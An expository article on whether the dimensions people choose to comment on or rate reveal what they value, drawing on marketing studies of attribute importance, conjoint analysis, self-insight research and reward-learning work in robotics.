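# Inferring what people value from what they choose to comment on or rate

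## What the choice of dimensions might reveal

People who review a hotel, explain a vote or give feedback on a chatbot's answer usually mention only a few aspects of what they are judging. Researchers in marketing, survey methodology and artificial intelligence have asked whether this selection shows what people value, and how much. A reliable way to infer values from comments would be useful, because comments are cheap to collect and don't require a questionnaire. But people also mention things for reasons other than caring about them.

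Suppose a hotel guest writes in an online review that the staff were kind and the station is five minutes away, but doesn't mention cleanliness. Staff, location and cleanliness are all *dimensions* on which someone can judge a hotel (marketing researchers usually call them attributes). The simplest explanation is that staff and location matter to this guest and cleanliness matters little or not at all, since people speak about what matters to them. Another is that the guest cares a great deal about cleanliness but found the room exactly as clean as expected, so had nothing to report. The room may also have been slightly off in a way the guest could not easily put into words.

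The inference that people comment on what they value has decent support. Hair and Bond (2017) conclude from theory and earlier evidence that people are more likely to notice, think about and remember the dimensions they consider important. *The importance of being selective*, a chapter on attitudes, says that people making a careful judgment select the relevant dimensions, assess the thing on each, and combine the assessments into an overall view. A comment might then show which dimensions a person selected. The chapter also suggests that people may form many everyday attitudes by habit or impulse, in which case there is less selection for a comment to show. *Deriving Attribute Utilities from Mental Representations of Complex Decisions* offers an economic version of the argument. It uses a model in which people include a dimension in their mental picture of a decision when they expect that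 to improve their choice, so an analyst can infer the value of each dimension from the picture. The paper illustrates this with 594 people's accounts of a hypothetical shopping trip.

A theory also supports the "as expected" reading. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) borrows from the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer the idea that a dimension stands out when its level contrasts with a reference level. The model ranks the dimensions by contrast. The first keeps its full weight, the second has its weight multiplied by a factor δ, the third by δ², and so on. The reference in that model is the average of the two options being compared. For a hotel guest, the natural reference is whatever the guest expected, so if a room is as clean as rooms usually are, cleanliness would rank last, however much the guest cares about it.

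As for the difficulty of finding words, *Attribute Identities Matter* analysed how people rate attributes on various characteristics and found that importance and cognitive difficulty were separate factors. So a dimension can be important and still be hard to judge, in that it takes a lot of effort or knowledge to say whether a thing is good or bad in that respect.

### What a weight is

"Matters to the guest" needs a definition before anyone can measure it. A *weight* is how much a person's overall judgment changes when one dimension changes by a stated amount. The usual way to write this down is the additive model:

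overall judgment = (weight₁ × level₁) + (weight₂ × level₂) + … + (weightₙ × levelₙ)

Suppose the guest judges two hotels on three dimensions, each from 0 to 10, with these invented numbers:

| Dimension | Weight per point | Hotel A | Hotel B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 0.0 |
| Staff | 0.3 | 9 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Location | 0.2 | 9 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Overall judgment | | 8.5 | 6.8 | 1.7 |

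Hotel A wins by 1.7 points, all from staff and location. Cleanliness has the largest weight but contributes nothing to the lead. If Hotel A's cleanliness score fell from 8 to 4, its total would drop to 6.5 and the guest would prefer Hotel B. The guest could truthfully explain the preference by praising only the staff and location, but a reader would be wrong to infer that the guest gives cleanliness little weight.

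The size of a weight depends on the stated amount of change in its dimension. A weight of 0.5 per point on a ten-point scale becomes 0.05 per point on a hundred-point scale, and nobody can say whether cleanliness outweighs location without specifying how much cleanliness and how many minutes' walk. The model also assumes that each extra point is worth the same as the last, which is often false. *Attribute value functions as global interpretations of attribute* (2012) reports two studies in which the curve linking an attribute's level to its value changed from concave to convex as the attribute became more important to the person. One number per dimension is therefore an approximation that is good over some stretch of the scale and poor elsewhere.

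Researchers compare comments with either *stated weights*, which they get by asking people how important each dimension is, or *derived weights*, which they estimate statistically from people's overall ratings or choices.

### Kinds of voluntary evaluation

The guest's review is an example of *voluntary evaluation*, in which a person gives a verdict on a dimension they were free to leave out. Each verdict on a single dimension is one *mention*, whether favourable or unfavourable.

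In a free comment, the guest chooses the dimensions, the words and the length, and an analyst must later decide that "five minutes from the station" is about location. Optional ratings remove that step because the website lists dimensions such as cleanliness and service, and the guest chooses which to rate. The list also reminds guests of dimensions they might not have thought of, so a rating is weaker evidence than a written comment that the guest cared about a dimension without being prompted. Tags picked from a menu, such as "quiet" or "good breakfast", fall between the two in openness. A tag often shows whether the guest's opinion is positive or negative, but not how strong it is.

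When someone asks a chatbot for a shorter answer, they identify length as a dimension and indicate that the answer was too long. Because they took the trouble to ask, the request is good evidence that length mattered to them on that occasion. It is much weaker evidence of how they value the things the answer got right, since people don't ask to change what is already fine.

A person who looks at the price and never at the warranty has also made a selection, though looking expresses no judgment and so is not strictly an evaluation. Knowing what people looked at still helps in interpreting weights derived from their choices. According to an article in the market research magazine Quirk's, when a statistical model of someone's choices assigns a small coefficient to an attribute, the person may have considered the attribute and not cared, or may have ignored it altogether. Researchers call the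 second case *attribute non-attendance*. The guest's silence about cleanliness is ambiguous in the same way.

### Salience, relevance and determinance

Much of the confusion about what comments reveal comes from the word "important", which can mean at least three things. *Salience* is how readily a dimension comes to mind or catches the eye. *Relevance* is how much a dimension matters to a person, whatever the options are. *Determinance* is how much a dimension affects the choice between the options on offer.

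The marketing researchers James Myers and Mark Alpert separated determinance from the rest in a 1968 article, *Determinant Buying Attitudes*, using car safety as their example. As Lindgren retells it in *The Convergent Validity of Selected Methods of Determinant Attribute Identification*, many buyers consider safety important but see no major differences in safety between the models they are comparing, so it does not decide which car they buy. In Myers and Alpert's method, people rate how important each attribute is and how much the competing brands differ on it. Researchers then multiply the two ratings and average the products over the sample, so an attribute scores high only if both ratings are high. This score is close to the last column of the hotel table, where weight times difference gave cleanliness a zero.

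The British government's guidance for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), uses the same example to warn against weighting criteria by their importance alone. If all the family cars score about the same on safety, the guidance tells analysts to give safety a much lower weight than the other criteria. That advice is sensible for choosing among those cars, but it would be a mistake to apply the low weight to a different set of cars or to conclude that the family would accept a dangerous one.

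Where the options do differ in safety, it can dominate. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* compared doctors' direct ratings of seven attributes with the weights implied by their choices between hypothetical treatments. The ratings were nearly flat, each attribute taking between 12.6% and 15.8% of the total. In the choices, safety for the fetus took 71%, and the drug's efficacy, which the doctors had rated highest, took under 6%. (The 71% depends partly on how far apart the researchers set the safety levels, which is exactly what one would expect of determinance.)

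Researchers had worried about gaps like this one for decades. *The Validity of Alternative Measures of Attribute Importance*, by Martin and Winteregg, describes a 1986 study in which Jaccard, Brinberg and Ackerman compared six ways to measure attribute importance for cars and birth control. The methods should have agreed, but the correlations between them ranged from 0.15 to 0.68, and only 4 of 30 exceeded 0.50.

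Van Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues gave what is now the standard explanation in *The validity of attribute-importance measurement* (2007). They reviewed the ten most common methods, found the same lack of agreement, and argued that much of it arises because the methods measure different senses of importance. When they re-examined existing research and sorted the methods by sense, methods for the same sense agreed with each other and methods for different senses diverged, which substantially reduced the apparent problem. On this account, direct rating scales measure relevance, while estimates from choices or from preferences between described products measure determinance. Because the re-examination used existing studies, it supports the sorting less strongly than a new study designed to test it would.

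Martin and Winteregg suspect instead that methods disagree when people have seldom bought the product and so have no firm weights. The 1986 respondents were college students, few of whom had bought many cars. If inexperience were the only cause, experienced buyers should give consistent answers.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from van Dam (2016), in *Sustainable Consumption And Marketing*, who surveyed 1,453 members of a Dutch household panel, mostly the people who did the food shopping. They rated ten food attributes from 1 to 7, as a measure of relevance. They also made 15 choices, each time picking the most important of four attributes, as a measure of determinance. The two measures correlated at 0.57 across all ten attributes, at 0.59 for price, taste and convenience, and at 0.32 for six attributes related to sustainability, such as animal welfare and fair trade. The respondents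 bought food every week, so unfamiliarity with the purchase can't explain much of the gap. The forced choices also predicted behaviour better. Over twelve weeks of scanned purchases by 1,112 of the households, they fitted who bought organic products more closely than the ratings did in every food category where van Dam could compare the two, and significantly so in 13. The forced choices measure what people would give up for what, but not how much the products on the shelf differed, so they only partly capture determinance in Myers and Alpert's sense.

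Expectations also matter. In *Improving attribute-importance measurement*, van Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2004) proposed separate measures for relevance and determinance. They found that determinance measures predicted better when they accounted for people's reference points, the levels against which people judge an attribute as good or bad.

### What a mention picks up

A mention most directly measures salience. Martin and Winteregg think any open question about importance probably does too, since respondents have to search their memory for product features and report what they find. People who comment unprompted do the same search with even less guidance.

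In *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice*, McCartt and Wells (2010) show that salience and relevance can differ widely in the same people. Interviewers asked 928 licensed American drivers what they would look for in a new vehicle, without reading out any options, and 21% named safety. When the interviewers then read out a list of factors, 86% of the same drivers called safety very important. Fuel economy led the unprompted answers by a wide margin, at 43%, but fell behind quality, safety and price on the list. McCartt and Wells attribute this partly to the survey's timing, in a severe downturn after record fuel prices, so the unprompted answers reflected what was on drivers' minds in February 2010.

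Still, the mentions carried some information about what people valued. Women named safety more often than men did (26% against 16%) and also more often rated it very important (92% against 79%). There is also evidence that the few dimensions people select contain most of the information needed to predict their overall view. *Which outcome expectancies are important in determining young adults' intentions* describes studies by van der Pligt and colleagues in which people rated a full list of considerations and then picked the three or five that mattered most to them. An attitude score computed from the picks alone predicted people's overall attitude better than a score from the whole list. Unlike hotel reviewers, though, those people were given a list and told to choose by importance.

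Researchers can rarely check directly whether the attributes people mention are the ones that influenced them, because nobody can see what moved a person. With an AI model, though, they can run the choice thousands of times. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) had several models choose hotels and give reasons, then compared how often the reasons cited each attribute with how much that attribute affected the choices. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 depending on the model. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons, while one model cited brand in 55% of its reasons although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence across the models. A decent overall correlation can therefore hide large mismatches on particular attributes, though people may misreport different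 attributes than the models did.

Lindgren's own study is the closest to the case of the silent hotel guest. For seven weeks, 237 students in Kent, Ohio, recorded which of six fast-food chains they had visited and why. They also rated how important nine attributes were and how much the chains differed on each, from 1 (very similar) to 6 (very different).

| Dimension | Rated importance | Perceived difference between chains | Share of reasons naming an attribute |
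|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 5.63 | 3.02 | 11% |
| Cleanliness | 5.35 | 2.45 | not listed |
| Fast service | 4.94 | 1.96 | 18% |
| Pleasant atmosphere | 4.79 | 2.41 | not listed |
| Convenient location | 4.60 | 2.97 | 32% |
| Friendly employees | 4.52 | 2.50 | not listed |
| Low regular prices | 4.46 | 2.39 | 9% |
| Variety or type of food | 4.20 | 2.71 | 20% |
| Special offers | 3.28 | 3.04 | 10% |

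Students rated cleanliness second in importance among nine attributes, but none of them gave it as a reason for their purchases. These figures give a rank correlation of about −0.14 between mentions and rated importance, and about 0.31 between mentions and perceived difference. Nine attributes are far too few to support a firm conclusion, but the direction is what Myers and Alpert would have predicted. Location, the most frequent reason, was also the only attribute in the top two under all four methods Lindgren compared.

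Fast service doesn't fit, because it was the third most common reason even though the students saw less difference between the chains on speed than on anything else. It is plausible that they were explaining why they chose fast food over eating at home or in a sit-down restaurant, rather than why they chose one chain over another. People who volunteer a reason have some comparison in mind but seldom say which one.

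## Measuring the weights used for comparison

Nobody can directly observe how much weight a hotel guest gives to cleanliness, so weights inferred from comments can only be compared with stated or derived weights. Stated and derived weights both have faults, and a disagreement with either does not necessarily mean that the weights inferred from comments are wrong.

### Asking people directly

The simplest method is to have people rate the importance of each dimension, for instance from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("critically important"). Ratings are quick and familiar, but they let people call everything important, and many do. People may also give answers they think look respectable.

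Dividing 100 points among the dimensions forces respondents to make trade-offs, because each point they give to cleanliness has to come from something else. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011) say in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* that even diligent respondents struggle to do this with ten or more attributes.

Ranking also forces people to choose, but it gives only an order, and converting that order into weights requires a somewhat arbitrary formula. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) describes several. For four dimensions, one formula gives weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, while another gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Depending on the formula, the top dimension counts either a third more than the second or twice as much.

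In maximum difference scaling, or *maxdiff*, people see a few dimensions at a time and pick the most and least important. After several rounds, a statistical model converts the picks into scores. The more consistently someone picks taste over price, the larger the estimated gap between their scores.

*An empirical test of six stated importance measures* (Chrzan and Golovashkina, 2006) compared ratings, 100 points and maxdiff with three less common methods. In Q-sort, people sorted attributes into categories of fixed size (one, two, four, two and one, from top to bottom). On an unbounded scale, people typed the letter I as many times as they liked to show how important an attribute was, and one person typed it 213 times. In magnitude estimation, one attribute had a score of 50 and people scored the others relative to it.

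The test was part of a commercial survey of 1,284 American customers of casual restaurants. They rated a restaurant chain overall and on ten attributes, and each completed two of the six methods, chosen at random, so about 428 people used each method.

| Method | Median time (seconds) | Discrimination between attributes (F) | Correlation with derived weights | Correlation with overall satisfaction |
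|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings | 38 | 209 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Q-sort | 75 | 357 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Unbounded scale | 79 | 125 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Magnitude estimation | 82 | 123 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 100 points | 88.5 | 166 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Maxdiff | 171 | 578 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

A higher F means the method separated the attributes more clearly relative to the noise in the answers. For the last column, Chrzan and Golovashkina multiplied each person's importance scores by that person's ratings of the restaurant, added up the products, and checked how well the totals tracked overall satisfaction.

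Maxdiff performed best on every measure except time, and Q-sort discriminated and predicted nearly as well in less than half the time. Ratings and the unbounded scale did worst, predicting satisfaction less well than a model that left out importance.

Part of that failure probably comes from how predicted satisfaction is calculated. In the 100-point task, everyone's weights add up to the same total, but a person who rates everything "critically important" gets a high predicted satisfaction for almost any restaurant. Correcting for scales without a true zero raised the figure for ratings from 0.30 to 0.48, but four of the other methods reached 0.60 or more after the same correction.

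Predicting satisfaction is also a fairly weak test of weights. John and Edwards point out that when dimensions are uncorrelated or rise and fall together, almost any set of weights produces nearly the same overall scores. People who like a restaurant tend to rate every aspect of it highly, so three methods could all score about 0.6 here without measuring the weights equally accurately.

All six methods ranked taste first and cleanliness second or third, and their average scores correlated at 0.87 or more, which is far better agreement than in the 1986 study of cars and birth control. But the methods gave different ratios between the weights. Taste was 1.02 times as important as cleanliness on the average ratings, 1.6 times in the 100-point task and 2.2 times in maxdiff. Any of these methods can be used to test whether people comment most on what they value most, but a researcher who wants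 to turn comments into numerical weights has to decide which method's ratios to use.

### Estimating weights from ratings and choices

Researchers estimate derived weights without asking people how important each dimension is. In *policy capturing*, a person makes overall judgments of many cases, such as job candidates or company shares, all described on the same dimensions. The researcher then uses regression to fit the additive model to these judgments, with an error term for whatever the model misses.

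The number of possible cases grows quickly with the number of factors. John and Edwards describe a study by Paul Slovic of how stockbrokers judge companies on 11 factors. Even with only two levels per factor, there are 2,048 combinations. Slovic needed just 128 of them, because a carefully balanced subset is enough if complicated interactions between the factors are negligible.

An equation like this usually describes people's judgments well. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, averaging 19 judges per task and 88 judgments per judge. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) The correlation between people's judgments and the equation's predictions averaged 0.80, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Much of the rest seems to be inconsistency in people's judgments. These correlated with the true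 outcomes at 0.55 on average, and Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that the judges' own equations, applied without error, would have reached 0.64.

Policy capturing works best when the researcher controls the cases. In an ordinary satisfaction survey, a diner who enjoyed the evening may give high marks for everything, and the researcher then can't use regression to tell which attribute produced the satisfaction. Chrzan and Golovashkina warn that some weights can even have the wrong sign, which would imply, for example, that rude service pleased customers. They used a more robust method, which divides the explained variation among the attributes. Taste received 30.5% and attentive servers 14.6%. Cleanliness, which had been in the top three on every stated measure, came last of the ten with 5.1%.

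The respondents may have overestimated how much they care about cleanliness. The restaurants may also have been clean enough that cleanliness rarely affected satisfaction, as in the example of the silent hotel guest. The survey can't separate these explanations, and its model accounted for only 36% of the variation in satisfaction.

*Conjoint analysis* gets around the problem of entangled attributes by inventing the options. People choose between hypothetical hotels whose cleanliness, staff and location vary independently. The usual model of such choices is the logit:

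probability of choosing A = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

V is an option's total value in the additive model. If Hotel A from the earlier table has a value of 8.5 and the other hotel has a value of 6.8, the guest chooses Hotel A 85% of the time. If Hotel A's cleanliness score falls from 8 to 4, its value drops to 6.5 and the guest chooses it 43% of the time. In practice, the researcher sees only the choices and looks for the weights that make those choices most probable.

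Doubling all the guest's weights would raise the 85% to 97%. The guest's priorities would stay the same, but their choices would be more predictable. The size of a logit weight depends partly on how consistently someone chooses, so comparisons between people should use the ratios among each person's own weights.

Stated weights can predict choices better than derived ones. Netzer and Srinivasan had people rank attributes and then divide 100 points between two attributes at a time, with a computer selecting the most informative pairs. In studies of digital cameras with 12 attributes and laptops with 14, these stated weights predicted people's later choices substantially better than a widely used form of conjoint analysis did. The long attribute lists probably favored the stated weights, since comparing two whole products on a dozen attributes is hard.

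### The range behind a weight

Conjoint studies typically report an attribute's importance as the difference in value between its best and worst levels, as *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes* explains. The result depends on which levels the researcher included. Suppose the same guest takes two surveys that differ only in how dirty the dirtiest hotel is:

| Dimension | Weight per point | Levels in survey 1 | Importance in survey 1 | Levels in survey 2 | Importance in survey 2 |
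|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.5 | 7 to 9 | 23% | 3 to 9 | 47% |
| Staff | 0.3 | 3 to 9 | 41% | 3 to 9 | 28% |
| Location | 0.2 | 2 to 10 | 36% | 2 to 10 | 25% |

In survey 1, cleanliness can add at most 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 to a hotel's value, out of a possible 4.4 for all three dimensions. In survey 2, it can add 3.0 out of 6.4, or 47%. Cleanliness goes from last place to first although the guest's values haven't changed. "Cleanliness has a weight of 47%" is therefore meaningless unless the reader also knows that the hotels' cleanliness ranged from 3 to 9.

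An ordinary importance rating doesn't specify the range from worst to best, so one guest may picture dust on a shelf while another pictures bedbugs. *Swing weighting* makes the range explicit. The guest imagines a hotel at the worst level on everything and chooses the single improvement, from worst to best, that would be most valuable. That improvement gets 100 points, and the guest scores the others relative to it. With the levels in survey 1, the guest in the example should give 100 to staff, 89 to location and 56 to cleanliness, which gives the same percentages as in the table.

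*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* tested swing weighting on a harder problem, the choice of a site for nuclear waste. Two hundred people weighted the attributes of possible sites using four methods. Swing weights were internally consistent and agreed fairly well with direct judgments of how many times as important one attribute was as another. Neither set matched the weights of managers at the US Department of Energy well, which the paper counts against both methods. The managers may have had different values from the participants, though, in which case the mismatch would not be evidence against the methods. Putting a price on each improvement gave the weights closest to the managers', but these differed from the weights the other methods produced.

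In *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance*, Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink (2002) tested real respondents, varying the range of an attribute's levels and, separately, the number of levels. They recorded the effect on five measures of importance: conjoint estimates, regression coefficients, graded comparisons between pairs, the spread in how attractive people found an attribute's levels, and self-reported importance ratings. The range affected all five. Even when people rate importance directly, they take some account of the options in front of them, so their ratings are not a pure measure of relevance.

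The number of levels affected only two of the measures, but it shouldn't have affected any. If hotels are between 5 and 15 minutes from the station, adding others at 8 and 12 minutes doesn't make location more important. In the conjoint estimates, adding two intermediate levels had about as much effect as tripling the range. Verlegh and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people spread their answers evenly over the available scale, which pushes the best and worst levels further apart when there are more levels between them. De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008), in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments*, attribute the effect partly to attention. Under either explanation, part of a derived weight can come from the survey's design.

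### Whether people know their own weights

Stated weights are useful only if people have some idea of what drives their judgments, which many psychologists long doubted. Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reported "serious discrepancies" between the weights people stated and those computed from their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) went further in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes and are sometimes unaware that a stimulus has affected their response.

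John and Edwards reviewed the evidence on weights and concluded that the 1971 verdict no longer held and may never have held. One of their objections was that some studies had compared stated weights with the share of variance each dimension explained, which depends on the square of its effect. If two unrelated dimensions have standardised effects of 0.6 and 0.3, the first affects the judgment twice as much as the second but explains four times as much of the variance. A person who correctly says "twice as important" then appears to overrate the minor dimension. Brehmer and Qvarnström found in 1976 that people understand a weight as the size of the effect, and that stated and computed weights were close under this definition.

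The review also describes a field study by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford of 30 people looking for jobs. The job a person eventually took ranked first under their stated weights in 18 cases, and under regression weights in 9. The sample was small, and people don't always get the job they want, but the study tested the weights against real decisions.

The review also describes a 1972 study of investment decisions by Slovic and colleagues, in which the average stated and computed weights correlated at 0.79 for business students but only 0.34 for stockbrokers. Slovic suggested that the brokers made these judgments almost automatically, while the students had only recently learned how. If so, experience can make people's accounts of their weights less accurate, which counts against the idea that measures disagree mainly because respondents are unfamiliar with the product.

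*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests that people may mistake what they paid attention to for what influenced their decisions. In one study, 32 British family doctors tried to recognise their own prescribing policies among those of their colleagues. They recognised the policies they had stated no better than those researchers had computed from their decisions. In another, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding on a prescription. Their ratings of how much each piece of information influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their decisions.

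The best recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described on nine attributes, and then report how much weight they gave each attribute. The choices of homes were hypothetical, but participants in the film study had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The correlation between each person's reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the film study. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

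About half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, so they only needed to name it to get a high score. Without single-attribute participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Correlation can also be high when the weights are very different, as John and Edwards had noted. With two dimensions, weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999. But the reported and fitted weights also differed only modestly, by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films on a scale from −1 to 1.

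Morris and colleagues showed observers the same choices and paid them for accuracy, but the observers' correlations were lower than those of the people who had chosen, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. If people only inferred their weights from their own behaviour, the observers should have done equally well, so this is good evidence that people know something about their weights that others can't learn from their choices. But the conditions were favourable. Unlike someone reviewing a hotel a week after the stay, the participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they reported straight afterwards.

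A thesis by Farber (2026) found much less insight. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods, only 12.9% named as most important the attribute with the largest weight estimated from their choices. With nine attributes, random guessing would have matched about 11% of the time. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, notes that such studies compare two reconstructions of a person's policy, one statistical and one elicited from the person. Poor agreement can come from a fault in either.

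### Which weight to use as the standard

A stated weight is the better standard when the claim is about what someone cares about in general, including dimensions on which the available options did not differ. Only a direct question can show that a guest who has always stayed in clean hotels would mind a dirty one. The question should force trade-offs between dimensions and specify the range of each, and plain importance ratings do neither. Stated weights are also often the only practical standard for individuals, because nobody can estimate ten weights from one or two reviews. PRISM, a data set of conversations with chatbots, records participants' stated priorities, so inferred weights can be compared with them.

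A derived weight is the better standard for testing whether the dimensions a person mentioned affected their ratings or choices. The options must have varied on those dimensions independently enough for a model to separate their effects, and over roughly the range that the commenters encountered. For example, a weight for cleanliness from a survey that included filthy hotels is the wrong benchmark for reviews of a well-run chain.

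Derived weights have another advantage if the British doctors are typical. People who have paid a lot of attention to a dimension may be more likely to comment on it and to call it important. Comments and stated weights could then agree closely even if neither had much to do with what they chose.

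## How a model gets from a mention to a weight

To work backwards from what a guest wrote to the weights that probably lay behind it, an analyst needs some account of how weights turn into comments. The usual shortcut of treating the most frequently mentioned topic as the most important can go badly wrong. A small model shows how, and what else the analyst needs to know.

### A model of one mention

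The model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers that don't come from any data set:

log-odds of mentioning a dimension = a × weight × deviation + ease − threshold

*Deviation* is how far the hotel's level on the dimension lies from what the guest expected, in either direction, from 0 (exactly as expected) to 1 (a great surprise). *Ease of judgment*, or ease for short, is how easy the hotel is to judge in that respect. The *threshold* is how much it takes to get this guest to write anything, so talkative people have low thresholds. The number *a* sets how strongly weight and deviation affect what the guest mentions. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A value of 0 means 50%, and in general:

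probability of a mention = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

The model multiplies weight by deviation because a guest has little reason to report a surprise about something unimportant, or that something important was exactly as expected. It adds ease as a separate term because people may mention things simply for being easy to judge, though how much ease matters has to be tested.

In this example, a guest cares most about cleanliness, then location, then staff. The guest's weights differ from those in the earlier hotel table. The value of a is 4, and the threshold is 1.

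| Dimension | Weight | Deviation | Ease | Log-odds | Chance of a mention | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 35% | 26% |
| Location | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 55% | 41% |
| Staff | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | 45% | 33% |

Suppose a hotel guest gives cleanliness the most weight and the staff the least. The room was about as clean as the guest expected, the staff were a great surprise, and anyone can judge the location from a map. The guest therefore mentions cleanliness least. An analyst who treated each feature's share of mentions as its weight would rank cleanliness last, below even the staff.

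Counting mentions works better when all the dimensions are equally surprising and equally easy to judge. If every deviation were 0.5 and every ease 0, the guest would mention cleanliness 50% of the time, location 40% and staff 35%. The order would be right, but the dimensions' shares of mentions (40%, 32% and 28%) would be much closer together than their weights.

To recover the weight itself, the analyst has to rearrange the equation:

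weight = (log-odds + threshold − ease) / (a × deviation)

For cleanliness this gives (−0.6 + 1 − 0) / (4 × 0.2) = 0.5, as it should. But the analyst needs to know everything on the right-hand side. The log-odds come from how often the guest mentions cleanliness over many comparable stays, whereas a single review gives only a yes or a no. To calculate the deviation, the analyst needs both the actual level of cleanliness and the level the guest expected. If the analyst thinks the deviation was 0.4 when it was 0.2, the estimated weight halves to 0.25. If the room was exactly as clean as expected, the weight drops out of the equation, and the guest mentions cleanliness 27% of the time however much they value it.

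An analyst who ignores ease would estimate a weight of 0.6 for location, twice the true figure. The threshold matters most in comparisons between people. A more talkative guest with the same weights and a threshold of 0 would mention cleanliness 60% of the time, more often than the first guest mentions anything. The analyst doesn't need to know the scale factor a, though, because it cancels out when one weight is divided by another. With data on both large and small deviations, the analyst can also measure how quickly mentions increase with deviation instead of counting them.

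Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, used a close relative of this model to produce artificial explanations for training robots. Their simulated person prefers one option to another and gives one reason:

probability of giving reason j = exp(weight_j × difference_j) / sum over all reasons k of exp(weight_k × difference_k)

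In the earlier choice between Hotels A and B, cleanliness contributed 0 to A's lead, staff 0.9 and location 0.8. By this formula, the guest would cite staff 43% of the time, location 39% and cleanliness 18%, so cleanliness again comes last despite having the largest weight. The formula has no term for ease or talkativeness, and it compares each dimension with the other option rather than with expectations. Hwang and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people give reasons this way.

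### Choosing which feedback to give

Robotics researchers have worked out formally how a choice of what to say can itself be evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wanted a general way for robots to learn a person's *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. In the simplest case this is the additive model again, with a weight for each dimension. They treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody listed. The probability of each choice follows the Boltzmann formula:

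probability of choosing option c = exp(β × reward of c) / sum over all options of exp(β × reward)

This is the logit from conjoint analysis, with a separate number, β, for the person's consistency. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. After each choice, the robot assigns more probability to those of the many possible reward functions that would have made the choice more likely.

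Inferring what a person values depends heavily on the options they passed over. A robot that stood still would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Interpreting words partly by what the speaker could have said instead is called *pragmatic* reasoning. Similarly, a guest's silence about cleanliness is informative to the extent that the guest would have mentioned cleanliness if it had mattered.

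Earlier experiments had found that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues' framework therefore treats a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected over what the robot did. Deviation plays a similar role in the mention model.

Their new idea was *meta-choice*. Once a robot accepts several types of feedback, people also choose which type to give. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm has revealed something by not nudging it. The person first picks a type:

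probability of choosing type i = exp(β₀ × expected reward from type i) / sum over all types of exp(β₀ × expected reward)

After choosing a type of action, the person picks a specific action within it, such as a particular nudge, with a probability given by the ordinary Boltzmann formula. The robot multiplies the probabilities of the two choices. β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the most useful type.

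Jeon and colleagues tested this on a small simulated grid where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. A simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the best choice, and in another a correction was better. One version of the robot learned only from the feedback it received, while a second also considered the type of feedback the person hadn't used.

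The second version learned more in both layouts. When the person switched it off, it became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected it, it learned that the goal was important, since the person could have switched it off instead. It also made better decisions in new environments. The advantage grew with β₀ and disappeared at β₀ = 0, when the person chose the type of feedback at random.

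The assumption can also do harm. In a simulation with 50 random reward functions, the robot sometimes had the wrong value for β₀. This barely affected its beliefs as long as the person chose types sensibly. But if the person chose at random and the robot treated the choice as informative, its beliefs went badly wrong and its decisions got worse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it's safer to ignore the choice of type when the person seems bad at making it. They add in a footnote that people might avoid some types because they take more effort, but the experiments leave effort out. Both problems matter for comments, because people may pick a topic on impulse or because it's easy to write about.

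A request to a chatbot fits the framework well because it changes the answer the user gets. Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and brevity a weight of 0.2, and the answer could be slightly more accurate (by 0.1) but is far too long (by 1.0). Fixing the accuracy would be worth 0.06 and fixing the length 0.20. With β = 10, the user would ask for a shorter answer 80% of the time. The mention model assumed the product of weight and deviation, but here that product is the value of fixing a fault.

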